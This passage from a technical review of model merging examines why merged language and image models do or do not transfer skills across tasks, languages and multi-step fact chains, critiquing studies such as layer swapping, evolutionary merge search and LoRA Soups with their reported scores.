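The average of n task vectors is then

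s + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

If the peculiar parts are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the average of n of them is shorter than any one by a factor of √n, while s keeps its full length. If each peculiar part is twice as long as s, a single task vector has a cosine of 0.45 with s, and the average of eight has a cosine of 0.82.

This would explain why gains grow with the number of parents, but only if the shared part, s, is useful for the new task. If it isn't, averaging just brings the model back toward the base. More parents don't guarantee a gain, since Cho and Jang merged eight and still scored below CLIP on every image task. The noise explanation is therefore incomplete until we know what s contains.

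A rival explanation is that each new parent brings another skill, which makes it more likely that some skill in the merge overlaps with the new task. The PaLM-2 study can't separate this coverage effect from the effect of noise, because every added parent also added a task category. Merging eight parents trained on the same category with different random seeds would help separate them. Those merges should also improve if noise is the cause, but should gain little if coverage is. Multitask models trained on two, four and six categories would show the effect of coverage without weight averaging, but the study's multitask model was always trained on all eight.

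### Learning how to answer

The shared part may plausibly be the format of the task. A plain pretrained model has learned to continue text, and may not treat a prompt as a question with a fixed set of answers. Any parent trained on questions and answers learns to do this, whatever the subject. CLIP doesn't need to learn a new format, because matching an image to a list of names is already close to its pretraining task. That might be why image merges gain so much less.

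The scoring in the PaLM-2 study rules out the simplest version of this idea. For these questions, Yadav and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the allowed answers and took the most probable one as its answer, so no model lost marks for rambling or odd phrasing. A model could still lose marks by favouring an answer that was a more common phrase.

If format explains the gains, they should be smaller when the base model has already been instruction-tuned. The multitask models' gains did shrink, from 62% to 12% at 8B, from 51% to 18% at 24B and from 72% to 5% at 64B. The eight-parent merges fit this explanation less well, because their gain fell from 35% to 9% at 64B but rose from 8% to 18% at 24B.

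Interference may have hidden the effect at 24B. On the parents' own tasks, the merge from the instruction-tuned 24B model kept 92% of the parents' performance, but the merge from the plain one kept only 46%, so it may also have lost what the parents had learned about format. The percentage gains are also relative to different base scores, so they don't show which gain is larger in points. Format explains the largest gain in the study well, but it is a poor explanation for the 18% gain at 24B because the base model there could already answer questions.

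A direct test would be to train the parent models on the same prompts with the correct answers shuffled. They would learn the format but not the skill, so merging them would show how much of the gain can come from format alone.

### Could one parent be enough?

All these explanations assume that the merged model can do something none of its parent models can do alone. Nobody has shown this for the PaLM-2 models, because Yadav and colleagues don't report the individual parent models' scores on held-out tasks.

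Those scores matter because a merge could improve on unseen tasks just by including one well-suited parent, without combining skills from several. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that a model fine-tuned on a single task, well chosen rather than typical, could beat one trained on more than 300 tasks by an average of 3.2 points across 11 unseen datasets.

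The average score could rise steadily with more parents even if only one parent were useful, because larger merges are more likely to include it. A random pair drawn from eight parents includes any particular one a quarter of the time, a random set of four includes it half the time, and the full set always does. In the instruction-tuned 64B model, the ratio rose from 1.00 with two parents to 1.03, 1.06 and 1.09 with four, six and eight. Dilution weakens this explanation, because in an average of all eight the useful parent would have to work at one eighth of its strength.

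An average over parent models doesn't show how well each one transferred. Fang and colleagues report that their seven T5-large parents averaged 88.0% on their own tasks and 53.8% on other tasks. The second average could mean that all seven transferred poorly, or that one did well and the others badly.

The best evidence that merging adds something comes from Hitit and colleagues, whose task-arithmetic merges beat every parent, though on benchmarks that some parents may have been trained for. The PaLM-2 study did not compare its merged models with every parent on the held-out tasks. Testing all 64 parents on the seven held-out datasets would have taken 448 evaluations, and the study ran about 9,000.

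## Can a merge apply one model's skill in another model's language or domain?

When a new task combines a skill from one parent model with a language or domain from another, the results range from merges that do worse than the base model to one that scores 22 points above its best parent.

### One object per style, one task per language

Tam and colleagues tested eight merging methods on the 120 new pairings of object and style from the first section, and on new pairings of task and language. For images, the parent models were 24 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32. For language, they fine-tuned five copies of mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters, each on one task in one language: question answering in English, entailment in Arabic, summarization in Thai, word meaning in German, and judging whether a question is answerable in Korean. They then tested the merged models on the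 same tasks in the other languages, wherever test data existed.

Four of the methods are new to this report. SLERP averages along an arc instead of a straight line. Fisher merging takes a weighted average in which a parent's value for a parameter counts for more if that parent's output is sensitive to that parameter. RegMean matches the parents' outputs layer by layer, as in the theory from the section on averaging. MaTS combines the ideas behind RegMean and Fisher merging. The table gives percentage accuracy for images and the average of each task's usual score for languages.

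| Model | Images, held-in | Images, unseen | Languages, held-in | Languages, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Plain average | 63.2 | 60.7 | 41.4 | 16.3 |
| SLERP | 63.1 | 60.7 | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.8 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 18.1 |
| DARE | 62.9 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 18.1 |
| TIES | 63.2 | 60.7 | 47.6 | 17.5 |
| Fisher merging | 63.5 | 60.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 |
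| RegMean | 66.2 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| MaTS | 66.4 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Multitask model | 78.6 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 18.8 |

For images, the methods that kept more of the parents' skills also did better on new pairings. The correlation between the two columns is 0.83 across the eight methods. But CLIP could already name most of these objects in most styles, and the best merges added only about two points.

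All the merges beat the multitask model on unseen images, where joint training lowered accuracy below CLIP's own. This may be because each style in the training set appeared with only four of the 24 categories. Quick line drawings, for example, always showed a fruit, a musical instrument, a sport or a tree. A jointly trained model can learn to use the style as a clue to the answer, but that clue is always wrong for the unseen pairings. A parent trained on only one style has no differences between styles to learn from. The merges' lead of about five or six points may therefore show only that they avoided relying on this clue, not that they combined two skills.

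Tam and colleagues also merged 24 LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that generates images from text. They scored how well each image matched its prompt. On new pairings, the base model scored 31.6, the multitask model 32.2 and the TIES merge 32.9. They also measured how far the generated images differed from real ones, where lower is better. The base model scored 93.9, the multitask model 75.8 and the plain average merge 69.2. Merging worked better here than joint training, both on pairings seen in training and on new ones.

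### Why the language merges fell below the base model

On the new language pairings, seven of the eight merges in the table scored below the original mT5. The multitask model, which was trained jointly on the same five datasets, also scored below it, so weight arithmetic can't be the only reason the skills failed to combine.

Tam and colleagues describe held-in and unseen performance as anticorrelated across languages. The correlation in the table is −0.88, but most of that comes from Fisher merging. Across the other seven methods, the correlation is −0.36, which is too weak to mean much. Fisher merging kept almost none of what the parent models had learned, scoring 26.7 on their tasks against 25.5 for the base model, yet it improved on the new pairings by five points.

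The TIES results are inconsistent. TIES scored 17.5 on unseen tasks in a comparison of computing costs, but between 20.0 and 26.1 in a separate test of ten values of λ, where every score was above the base model's. In that test, λ = 1 was the best setting for the parents' own tasks but the worst for the new pairings, for which λ = 0.1 was best. Tuning on held-in tasks, which Tam and colleagues consider safe in general, would therefore have selected λ = 1.

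One possible explanation is that each language came with just one task. The Thai parent was trained on Thai text only for summarization, so a merge that preserves this parent well may also summarize any Thai input, including a passage with a question attached. This would explain why the multitask model failed and why Fisher merging, which preserved the least, did relatively well. Reading the wrong answers would be an obvious way to test this, but nobody has done it.

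### Adding more parents

Tam and colleagues also varied the number of parent models by drawing random subsets of the full collection. They conclude that as the number grows, scores on held-in tasks fall and scores on unseen tasks rise, and that both trends level off at about ten parents.

Merging two image classifiers by plain averaging gave 68.9% accuracy on the parents' own tasks, 10 points above CLIP. That lead shrank to 3.6 points with ten parents and 2.4 with 23. On unseen pairings, accuracy rose from 57.2% with two parents to 60.3% with ten, but only to 60.6% with 23. CLIP scores 59.4% on these pairings, so merges of two, three or four parents scored below it, and merges of six or more scored above it.

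CLIP's unseen score is the same for every number of parents, which implies that the test pairings did not change. Two parents can supply both the category and the style for at most two of the 120 pairings. Much of the early rise may therefore come from adding the missing categories and styles, or from diluting the distortions each parent introduces, rather than from combining a given pair of skills better.

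The language experiment had only five parent models and does not show the same trend. As the number of parents rose from two to five, the plain average's score on held-in tasks fell from 49.8 to 41.4. Its score on unseen tasks was 17.1 with two parents, 17.9 with three, 17.3 with four and 16.3 with five. The claim about levelling off at ten parents applies only to images.

### Swapping layers to do mathematics in Swahili

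Merges designed for one particular combination give better results. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in languages with almost no mathematical training data. They fine-tuned two kinds of parent from Llama 3.1 8B, one on English word problems and the other on general instructions, without mathematics, in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

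Instead of averaging the two parents everywhere, they took whole layers from one or the other. If a model consists of input layers, middle layers and output layers applied in turn, the merge computes

output_L(middle_M(input_L(x)))

where L is the language parent and M the mathematics parent. In the 32-layer Llama, the language parent supplied three to five layers at the bottom and up to two at the top, sometimes with a few averaged layers at the joins. This is still task arithmetic, with a coefficient of 1 for one parent and 0 for the other that switches from layer to layer.

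The idea relies on earlier evidence that models trained mostly on English convert other languages into a largely shared internal form in their first layers and convert it back in their last layers. The middle layers could then do the mathematics whatever language the problem was written in. Such a merge also has a good chance of working because both parent models stay close to the same base model, so the middle layers of one can still process the output of the other's input layers.

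The test was MGSM, 250 school mathematics problems translated into several languages. The table gives average scores in percent for three parents of each kind and for the nine merges that pair them.

| Language | Base model | Language parents | Mathematics parents | Plain averages | Layer swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
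| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

The swaps beat both kinds of parent in Swahili and Telugu, by almost three points, but fell behind the mathematics parents in Bengali and Japanese. The swaps and the mathematics parents both average about 32.7% over the four languages. The last column shows results for one default configuration. Choosing the best configuration for each language, on the same test problems, raises the average only to 33.7%. Bandarkar and colleagues claim a 10% improvement over the parents and other merging methods, but these averages do not support that claim if the comparison is with the stronger parent.

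In Swahili, models trained on both datasets together averaged 32.1%, practically the same as the swaps. The best swap beat the best jointly trained model by 37.2% to 32.8%, but it was selected from nine pairs in several configurations, while the jointly trained model was the best of only three. With 250 questions, a score near 32% has a standard error of about three points from chance alone.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025) repeated the experiment with four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, the base models scored 19.0%, the mathematics parents 19.6% and the language parents 20.3%. Training on the mixed data gave 20.4%, and layer swapping gave 21.5%.

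The advantage is statistically significant, and it comes from four different models, which strengthens the evidence. But the advantage is tiny. The reported scores use the best of three ways to divide up the layers, which slightly favours layer swapping. More importantly, the same base models solve 78.4% of the problems in English, and layer swapping closed about 4% of the gap between English and the three target languages.

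### Do language and mathematics use separate weights?

Layer swapping assumes that the two skills depend on largely different weights. Bandarkar and colleagues first looked at where fine-tuning had changed Llama most. In the language parents, the biggest changes were in the attention weights of the first few and last few layers. In the mathematics parents, the first 16 layers had hardly changed, and most of the changes were in the second half.

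Large changes are not necessarily important, so they also tried undoing some of them. Resetting the first five and last two layers of the mathematics parents to their original values left the gains in mathematics intact. This result, which they call a breakthrough, is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had already found that the gains survived as long as 70 to 80% of the weights kept their updates. Resetting seven of the 32 layers leaves 78% of the layers updated, so perhaps the gains would have survived resetting almost any seven.

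Bandarkar and Peng ran the missing control by training their four models on English mathematics with various layers frozen, then testing them on English problems. The base models scored 78.4%, and full training raised this to 80.1%. With the supposed language layers frozen, the scores were 79.4 to 79.8%. With the allocation reversed, so that only the bottom eight and top four layers were trained, the score was 78.2%, no better than the base models.

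This is the right experiment, and the result matched the prediction. But these models had so little left to learn from mathematics training that the argument depends on about 16 answers in every 1,000. The reversed allocation also trained fewer layers, 12 instead of 20 or more, which could explain some of the difference.

Bandarkar and Peng also found that swapping layers between fully trained parents gave 21.5%, while swapping between parents that had trained only the layers they would contribute gave 20.4%. If the skills were fully separate, training the layers that the merge throws away should not have mattered. They suggest that the extra weights make training easier, even if the changes to those weights turn out to be unnecessary. The useful changes may therefore end up in separate layers even though the model learned them by training all its layers together.

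Independent support comes from a different kind of network, the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. In such a model, *RA-MoE* (2026) compared the sets of middle-layer sub-networks that matter for a task, measuring overlap as the number two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same mathematics problems in English, Chinese and Spanish, the overlap averaged 0.458. Between mathematics and a general knowledge exam, both in English, it was 0.054, slightly less than chance. Which middle-layer sub-networks matter therefore seems to depend much more on the task than on the language, at least for these three languages, which have plenty of training data.

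Two languages, on the other hand, do not use separate sets of neurons. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to translate between English and each of four Indian languages. In the middle and upper layers, the parents used nearly the same neurons at nearly the same rates, but the pattern of activity in the last layer differed with the language they wrote. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, parents that all wrote English scored 0.78 to 0.89 in that layer, while parents that wrote different languages scored 0.10 to 0.25.

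Accordingly, merging failed for the models that translated out of English. Gain and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference. Merging the four parents that translated into English gave averages of 21 to 22, about twice the base model's 10.8. Merging the four that translated out of English gave 0.3 to 3.6, compared with 2.3 for the base model and 11.2 for a jointly trained model. These were all held-in tasks, so the scores don't directly test new combinations, but they suggest why averaging parents that write in different languages goes wrong. Layer swapping largely avoids the problem because it involves only one target language and usually takes the last layers from a single parent.

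### Searching for a Japanese mathematics model

The largest gain comes from Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. They used DARE with TIES to merge three public models based on Mistral 7B, one for Japanese and two for English mathematics (WizardMath and Abel). Each model had two settings, its weight in the merge and how many of its changes to keep. An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 combinations of these six numbers, favouring values near those that had already scored well.

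They scored each attempt on 1,069 mathematics problems translated into Japanese. The final test was the Japanese version of MGSM, whose 250 problems come from the same English collection as the 1,069 but do not overlap with them. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base model) | 2.0 |
| Japanese parent | 9.6 |
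| WizardMath | 18.4 |
| Abel | 30.0 |
| TIES merge, standard settings | 4.4 |
| DARE with TIES, standard settings | 35.2 |
| DARE with TIES, after the search | 52.0 |
| WizardMath fine-tuned on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |

The tuned merge beats its best parent by 22 points. The same recipe with standard settings beats that parent by five, so most of the gain came with the search. The search used over a thousand examples of the target task with their answers, so this is not zero-shot transfer. But the six numbers it tuned can't store much mathematics or Japanese, so those skills must have come from the parents, and the search only used the examples to balance them. Fine-tuning on the same examples could change far more weights, but it reached only 43.2% with the best of the three parents.

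Part of the gain may come from getting a capable model to write its working in Japanese, which is useful but easier than passing on the ability to reason. WizardMath solves 83.2% of such problems in English, so its 18.4% in Japanese reflects trouble with the language, and some of its failures may have been correct solutions written in English. Akiba and colleagues found such answers when they examined a larger mathematics parent, based on Llama 2 13B, alongside a model that combined its layers with those of a Japanese parent. They don't say how many of the 22 points come from the switch to Japanese.

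The result does hold up in several variations. With two parents based on Llama 2 13B, which scored 13.2% and 8.0%, the tuned merge reached 31.2%. Adding four irrelevant parents, such as a German model and a biomedical one, lowered the 7B merge only from 50.0% to 48.4%, though adding eight lowered it to 40.8%. (The starting point is 50.0% here because these runs forced the weights to add up to a fixed total.)

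The search also improved skills it was not optimising for. The merged model averaged 70.5 on nine tests of general Japanese, compared with 66.1 for the Japanese parent. About half of that gain comes from one of the nine tests, MGSM, but the score on a set of quiz questions also rose from 68.0 to 77.7, although no parent scored above 69.0.

The same approach worked across domains. Akiba and colleagues merged the Japanese model with the language component of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. On questions about pictures of Japanese subjects, the merged model scored 51.2 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 41.1 for LLaVA. Non-Japanese answers again scored zero. TIES with standard settings scored 46.5, achieving about half of the gain without a search.

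Later work reduced the computation such searches need. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimated each candidate merge's score on the full set of problems from its answers to a small sample. Testing each candidate on 2% of the Japanese set cut the computation about fifty-fold and produced merges that matched those evolved on the full set. The saving in target data is smaller, because each parent still has to answer the full set once. Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, report bringing a Thai model's reasoning up to the level of DeepSeek R1 without loss of Thai, but they combined merging with selected training data, so the result can't be attributed to merging alone.

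### What could reconcile these results

The studies differ most obviously in how they tuned their merges. Tam and colleagues did not use the target combinations, Bandarkar and colleagues used the target test to compare a handful of layer arrangements, and Akiba and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on labelled problems. Without the search, the merges with standard settings ranged from far below the best parent to slightly above it, so the usual methods can miss a good merge.

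Still, tuning can't explain everything, because the experiments also differ in how well the models knew the language. Akiba's Japanese parent came from a model trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. Bandarkar and Peng trained their language parents on fewer than 80,000 examples, starting from models that could barely work in the target language. Falcon 3, for instance, solved 3.6% of the problems in Telugu and 78.4% in English. Across their four models, training on the language helped more than training on mathematics, which suggests that language was the bottleneck, and tuning the merge coefficients can't add knowledge of a language that neither parent has.

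However, merging isn't always more useful when the model is better at the language. In the first layer-swapping study, Llama was stronger in Japanese than in the other three languages, but the mathematics parents did better in Japanese than the merged models because their English training had already carried over. A merge helps most when the model is good enough at the language to process the problem, but not good enough for the skill to carry over without merging.

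Gain and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge more directly by moving to German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which their base model translated into much better. This stronger starting point kept the merges from collapsing, but they still lost most of what their parents had learned. The best merge averaged 20.9, against 19.4 for the base model and 24.8 for joint training.

Separability helps explain why merging one mathematics parent with one language parent works better than merging five parents that were each trained in a different language, but it probably isn't the full explanation. In the layer-swapping experiments, the language parents were trained on translation, question answering and other tasks in the target language, so the language wasn't tied to a single task. Tam and colleagues' Thai parent was trained only on summarization. Replacing it with a parent trained on many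 tasks in Thai, while keeping the same eight merging methods, would show whether their merges failed because languages are hard to combine or because each parent had learned its language and its task as a single skill.

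## Can a merge chain facts or reasoning steps learned by separate models?

Some questions take two steps in order, unlike solving a mathematics problem in Japanese, which takes two skills at once. To say where Anna's spouse lives, a model must find that Anna is married to Ben and then look up Ben's home. In the marriage experiment from the first section, one adapter learned the marriages and another learned the homes. Chen and colleagues found that the two together could almost never answer the two-step question, and they explain why with a short algebraic argument.

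### Why the sum of two updates gives a mixture of answers

The algebra is for a single-layer language model. The layer represents a prompt as a list of numbers h, and a matrix W turns h into a score for every possible answer. Fine-tuning changes only W.

Suppose the base model names Max as Anna's spouse, and an adapter has to change this to Ben. Write e(Ben) for the list of scores with 1 for Ben and 0 for every other answer. Proposition 1 gives the smallest rank-one update that makes the change:

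ΔW = [e(Ben) − e(Max)] hᵀ / ‖h‖²

h is the activity for the prompt "Anna, spouse". Multiplying this update by h gives e(Ben) − e(Max), which moves one point from Max to Ben. For another prompt, with activity h′, the update makes the same change, scaled by hᵀh′/‖h‖², which measures how much the new prompt resembles the old one. The second adapter, which changes Ben's home from Rome to Cairo, has the same form, with the activity for "Ben, home" in place of h.

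The two-step prompt is "Anna, spouse, home". It resembles the first adapter's prompt because both contain "Anna" and "spouse", and the second adapter's because both contain "home". The sum of the two adapters therefore changes the scores by

c₁[e(Ben) − e(Max)] + c₂[e(Cairo) − e(Rome)]

where c₁ and c₂ are the two degrees of resemblance. The correct change would contain only the second bracket, so the sum is wrong, which is Theorem 2. If c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 0.3, the adapters favour Ben, who is not even a place. Ben appears only as an output, and nothing in the calculation goes on to look up his home.

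A larger coefficient on the second adapter would put Cairo ahead, but only by luck. Suppose the adapters have also learned that Carl is married to Dora and that Dora lives in Delhi. The question about Anna mentions neither Ben nor Dora, so it resembles "Ben, home" and "Dora, home" equally. The second adapter then raises Cairo and Delhi by the same amount, so no coefficient can put Cairo ahead of Delhi. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to other linear ways of weighting adapters, including weights that depend on the input.

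They acknowledge that the proof covers only one layer. This is a serious limitation because one layer can do only one lookup. The base model in the proof gets two-step questions right only because W stores the answer to each one separately. A single adapter trained on both facts would fail by the same algebra, so the theorem doesn't show that merging is the problem. A real model has dozens of layers and could, in principle, find Ben in an early layer and his home in a later one.

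### The marriage test on models from 3 to 70 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues ran the test on six models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and three smaller models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They wrote 100 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a home, phrased each question in 50 ways, and kept two of the phrasings for the final test. One version of the chains used invented names and places, a second used invented names and real places, and a third used famous names and real places with false facts, so that Barack Obama might be married to Madonna.

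They combined the adapters by plain averaging and by a routing method called Arrow. Arrow keeps the adapters separate rather than merging them into one network, and at every layer it gives more weight to the adapter that best matches the token being processed. Neither method needs training data.

With only the marriage adapter and the home adapter, neither method scored above 8.8% on any model or version of the test, even though the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Using a larger model didn't help, as the 70-billion-parameter model scored between 0% and 5.9%.

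In one control, a single adapter trained on both sets of facts scored between 0% and 10.9%, so the models failed even when one set of weights held all the facts. In another, an adapter trained on the two-step answers memorized them all and scored 100%. When the researchers averaged it with the other two adapters, the merged model scored only between 2% and 57%. Plain averaging therefore has trouble keeping facts, apart from any trouble chaining them.

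### Adding worked examples to the training

Chen and colleagues then gave both adapters extra training data about other, invented people. This data included single facts of both kinds and two-step questions with worked answers that name the spouse, give the spouse's home, and then state the conclusion. The test still used the famous names, and each adapter still had only its half of the facts about them.

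Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1% with Arrow, but was only 2% to 14.7% with plain averaging of the same adapters. The high scores are therefore evidence for routing between adapters, but provide little evidence for merging them.

Written steps probably help because they split one two-step question into two single-step ones. Once the model has written that Obama's spouse is Madonna, it only has to output where Madonna lives, which the home adapter learned directly. Arrow can give more weight to the marriage adapter during the first sentence and to the home adapter during the second, whereas plain averaging keeps both at half strength throughout. With written steps, the situation is close to the one in which Kumar and colleagues proved that combining outputs works, where only one parent is useful at each step.

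The researchers also varied what they added to the training. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the six models, in percent.

| Added to the adapters' training | Arrow routing | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1–8.8 | 2.9–7.8 |
| Single facts and worked two-step answers | 73.5–95.1 | 2–14.7 |
| Single facts and two-step answers without the working | 1–11.8 | 1–6.9 |
| Full addition, marriage adapter only | 8.8–12.7 | 2–6.1 |
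| Full addition, home adapter only | 10.8–35.3 | 2–6.9 |
| Worked two-step answers only | 40.2–87.3 | 2.9–11.8 |
| Worked answers and the adapter's own kind of single fact | 27.5–89.9 | 4.9–6.9 |
| Single facts and worked answers for other pairs of relations | 43.1–92.2 | 2–7.8 |

Including the reasoning steps mattered most. Without them, the same questions and answers were almost useless. Both adapters also needed the extra data. Adding single facts helped the smallest model more than the largest, raising the smallest model's score from 40.2% to 73.5% and the largest model's from 87.3% to 90.3%.

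The last row is the most interesting for transfer. The marriage adapter was trained on worked answers about where someone's spouse studies, and the home adapter on worked answers about where someone's child lives. Neither was trained on answers about where someone's spouse lives, but five of the six models scored above 80% on that question. Each adapter had still been trained on its own relation as one of the two steps, so Chen and colleagues are only half right to call the relations in these examples completely different from those in the test. The models had to combine two familiar steps in a new pair, which is real compositional generalization, though it occurred only with routing.

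The researchers also conclude that chaining works better when the base model has already learned the names involved. When they reversed the setup, testing facts about invented people and using famous names in the worked examples, Arrow scored 5% to 11% with the Qwen models and 42% to 65% with the DeepSeek models.

Combining more adapters did not work as well as including worked examples in every adapter's training data. The researchers trained five adapters on single relations and five more on pairs of those relations, then tested all ten together on a sixth pair. The best score was 21.1% with Arrow and 2% with plain averaging.

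### Models trained on all the facts fail too

If a jointly trained model can't chain new facts either, a merged model's failure to do so is weak evidence about merging. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports almost the same test without merging. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on invented marriages and birthplaces together. Chen and colleagues describe this as full fine-tuning, with no adapters. The training data included two-step answers for 450 chains, and the test used 243 others.

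The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, but when they had to answer a two-step question immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. They all did well when they could write out the steps. In a follow-up with Llama, removing the worked examples from the training data made this written reasoning much worse. So worked examples help single models too, not only pairs of adapters, and the low-rank form of an adapter can't be the whole reason for the failure.

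Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the facts were in the wrong layers. They trained the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the middle ones, so the two lookups could happen in the right order. The model still couldn't answer without writing out the steps. Layer swapping could arrange the facts in a merged model similarly, but this result suggests that wouldn't be enough.

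More recently, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reported a similar result with LoRA adapters. The fine-tuned models learned single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance on questions that required two or three steps.

Chaining is more likely to work if only one of the two facts is new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama facts such as the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created those languages. Llama often knew the creators from pretraining, and it answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out any steps.

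*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and the model is asked who leads that person's country. It needs a representation of Japan in its middle layers, where the second lookup begins. According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" at the end but leaves the middle layers representing the old country. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on one form of the test was between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method. It rose to about 55% when Shi inserted the model's own representation of the new country at the right place and changed nothing else.

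Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the model's representation of "that person's country" toward the new country. The term acts late in the network (layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B), at the layer where the second lookup finishes reading that representation. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 213 two-step questions rose from 30% to 71%, although the training data contained no two-step questions. The unedited model scores 54% on the same chains with its original facts. These were ordinary LoRA adapters, so the result is evidence against the view that an adapter can't support chaining.

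It doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, though, because Shi used one adapter at a time and the second fact came from pretraining. The obvious next experiment is to train a marriage adapter Shi's way and merge it with a home adapter. If Shi is right, the merge should do better than 8.8%, at least with names the base model knows. Merging two fully fine-tuned models, each trained on half of the facts, also seems to be untested.

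### Merging adapters that each store a document

If merging could chain facts, people could store each document in its own adapter and merge the relevant adapters when a question needs several sources. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Parametric RAG, had answered such questions effectively by merging adapters for short, clearly separate documents.

In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) doubt that this success extends to harder material. They point out that the earlier tests used short Wikipedia passages that the model had probably seen in pretraining. Their own tests used documents that Qwen3-8B could answer few questions about without help. On questions about company earnings reports, the adapter for the top search result alone scored 34.5%. Averaging the adapters for the top three results lowered this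 to 4.9%, compared with 2.9% for the model with no document. When the researchers merged five adapters, TIES, DARE and one other method scored within about one point of plain averaging.

A single adapter trained on all the documents did better than the three-way merge, but still scored only 13.0%. Most of these questions need only one document, so the experiment measures interference and dilution rather than chaining. But a merge that has lost the first fact can't use it in a second step.

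*Latent Merger* (2026) reports a small success with questions that need two documents. It starts with a network that reads a document and generates an adapter for it, then trains a second network to combine the compressed descriptions from which these adapters are made. Accuracy on two-step Wikipedia questions rose from 36% to 42% when the training included such questions and a teacher model that could read both documents. A version trained on ordinary reading questions did no better than averaging. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) tried a similar test on film facts but got no usable result, because the model also failed when its prompt contained the stored facts for both films.

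### From easier to harder mathematics problems

Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic task using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems whose names and numbers can be changed. They trained one adapter on the standard problems and the other on versions with one extra condition, such as a phone tariff that changes after 25 minutes. The test problems had two extra conditions. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 problems.

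| Model | Base model | Plain averaging | Arrow routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1.5B | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Mathematics-trained, 1.5B | 47 | 24 | 19 |
| Mathematics-trained, 7B | 68 | 34 | 27 |

The general model's gain was five problems. Both mathematics models lost about half their accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the adapters, which had learned from solutions in ordinary language, stopped these models from using code. In the smaller mathematics model, the share of solutions with code fell from 12% to zero, and the share with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%. But accuracy fell by 23 points, so losing the coded solutions would explain only about half the drop, even if all of them had been correct.

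Chen and colleagues then retrained the adapters on solutions written as reusable Python code. With the small mathematics model, the best combination scored 20%, compared with 18% for the base model given the same prompt. With the larger one, it scored 40%, compared with 47% for the base model. They see modest improvements in these results, but the small model's gain of two problems in a hundred could easily be chance.

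I find this test less informative than the marriage one. The two adapters learned the same kind of problem at two lengths, so they didn't hold separate halves of a solution. The results also don't show how each adapter did alone on the hardest problems. Fine-tuning a specialized model on plain solutions might have caused the damage before the merge.

### Mathematics and code together

The best-known positive result comes from *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024), which trained one adapter for Llama-7B on mathematics problems and another on general coding. The test, GSM-Hard, has school problems with very large numbers, such as pies cut into 425,558 pieces. The model writes a short Python program and a computer runs it, so the model has to understand the problem and code the solution but doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

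| Model | Accuracy on GSM-Hard (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9 |
| Coding adapter | 8.0 |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2 |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8 |
| Merge with learned weights | 21.1 |

The merge gives each adapter its own weight in every layer. Prabhakar and colleagues learned these weights from a sample of about 5% of the two adapters' training data. Fixed equal weights did worse.

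The merge beat its best parent by seven points, a clear gain on 1,319 problems. It solved about 30 more problems than the jointly trained model, partly because that model didn't always write code when asked.

Prabhakar and colleagues go further and argue that the merge must have solved problems that neither parent could. The mathematics adapter adds about eight percentage points to the base model's score and the coding adapter about two, so together they should cover at most 16% of the problems, but the merge solved 21%. This assumes that both adapters still solve everything the base model solved. If they don't, the two could cover up to 22.2%, which is more than the merge solved. Comparing the models' answers problem by problem would show whether the merge solved any that neither parent could.

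Chen and colleagues make two objections. The first is that the method needs extra data to set the weights. It does, but the data came from the parents' own tasks, so it contained no information about the target. This requirement is more of a problem for someone who has downloaded two adapters without their training data.

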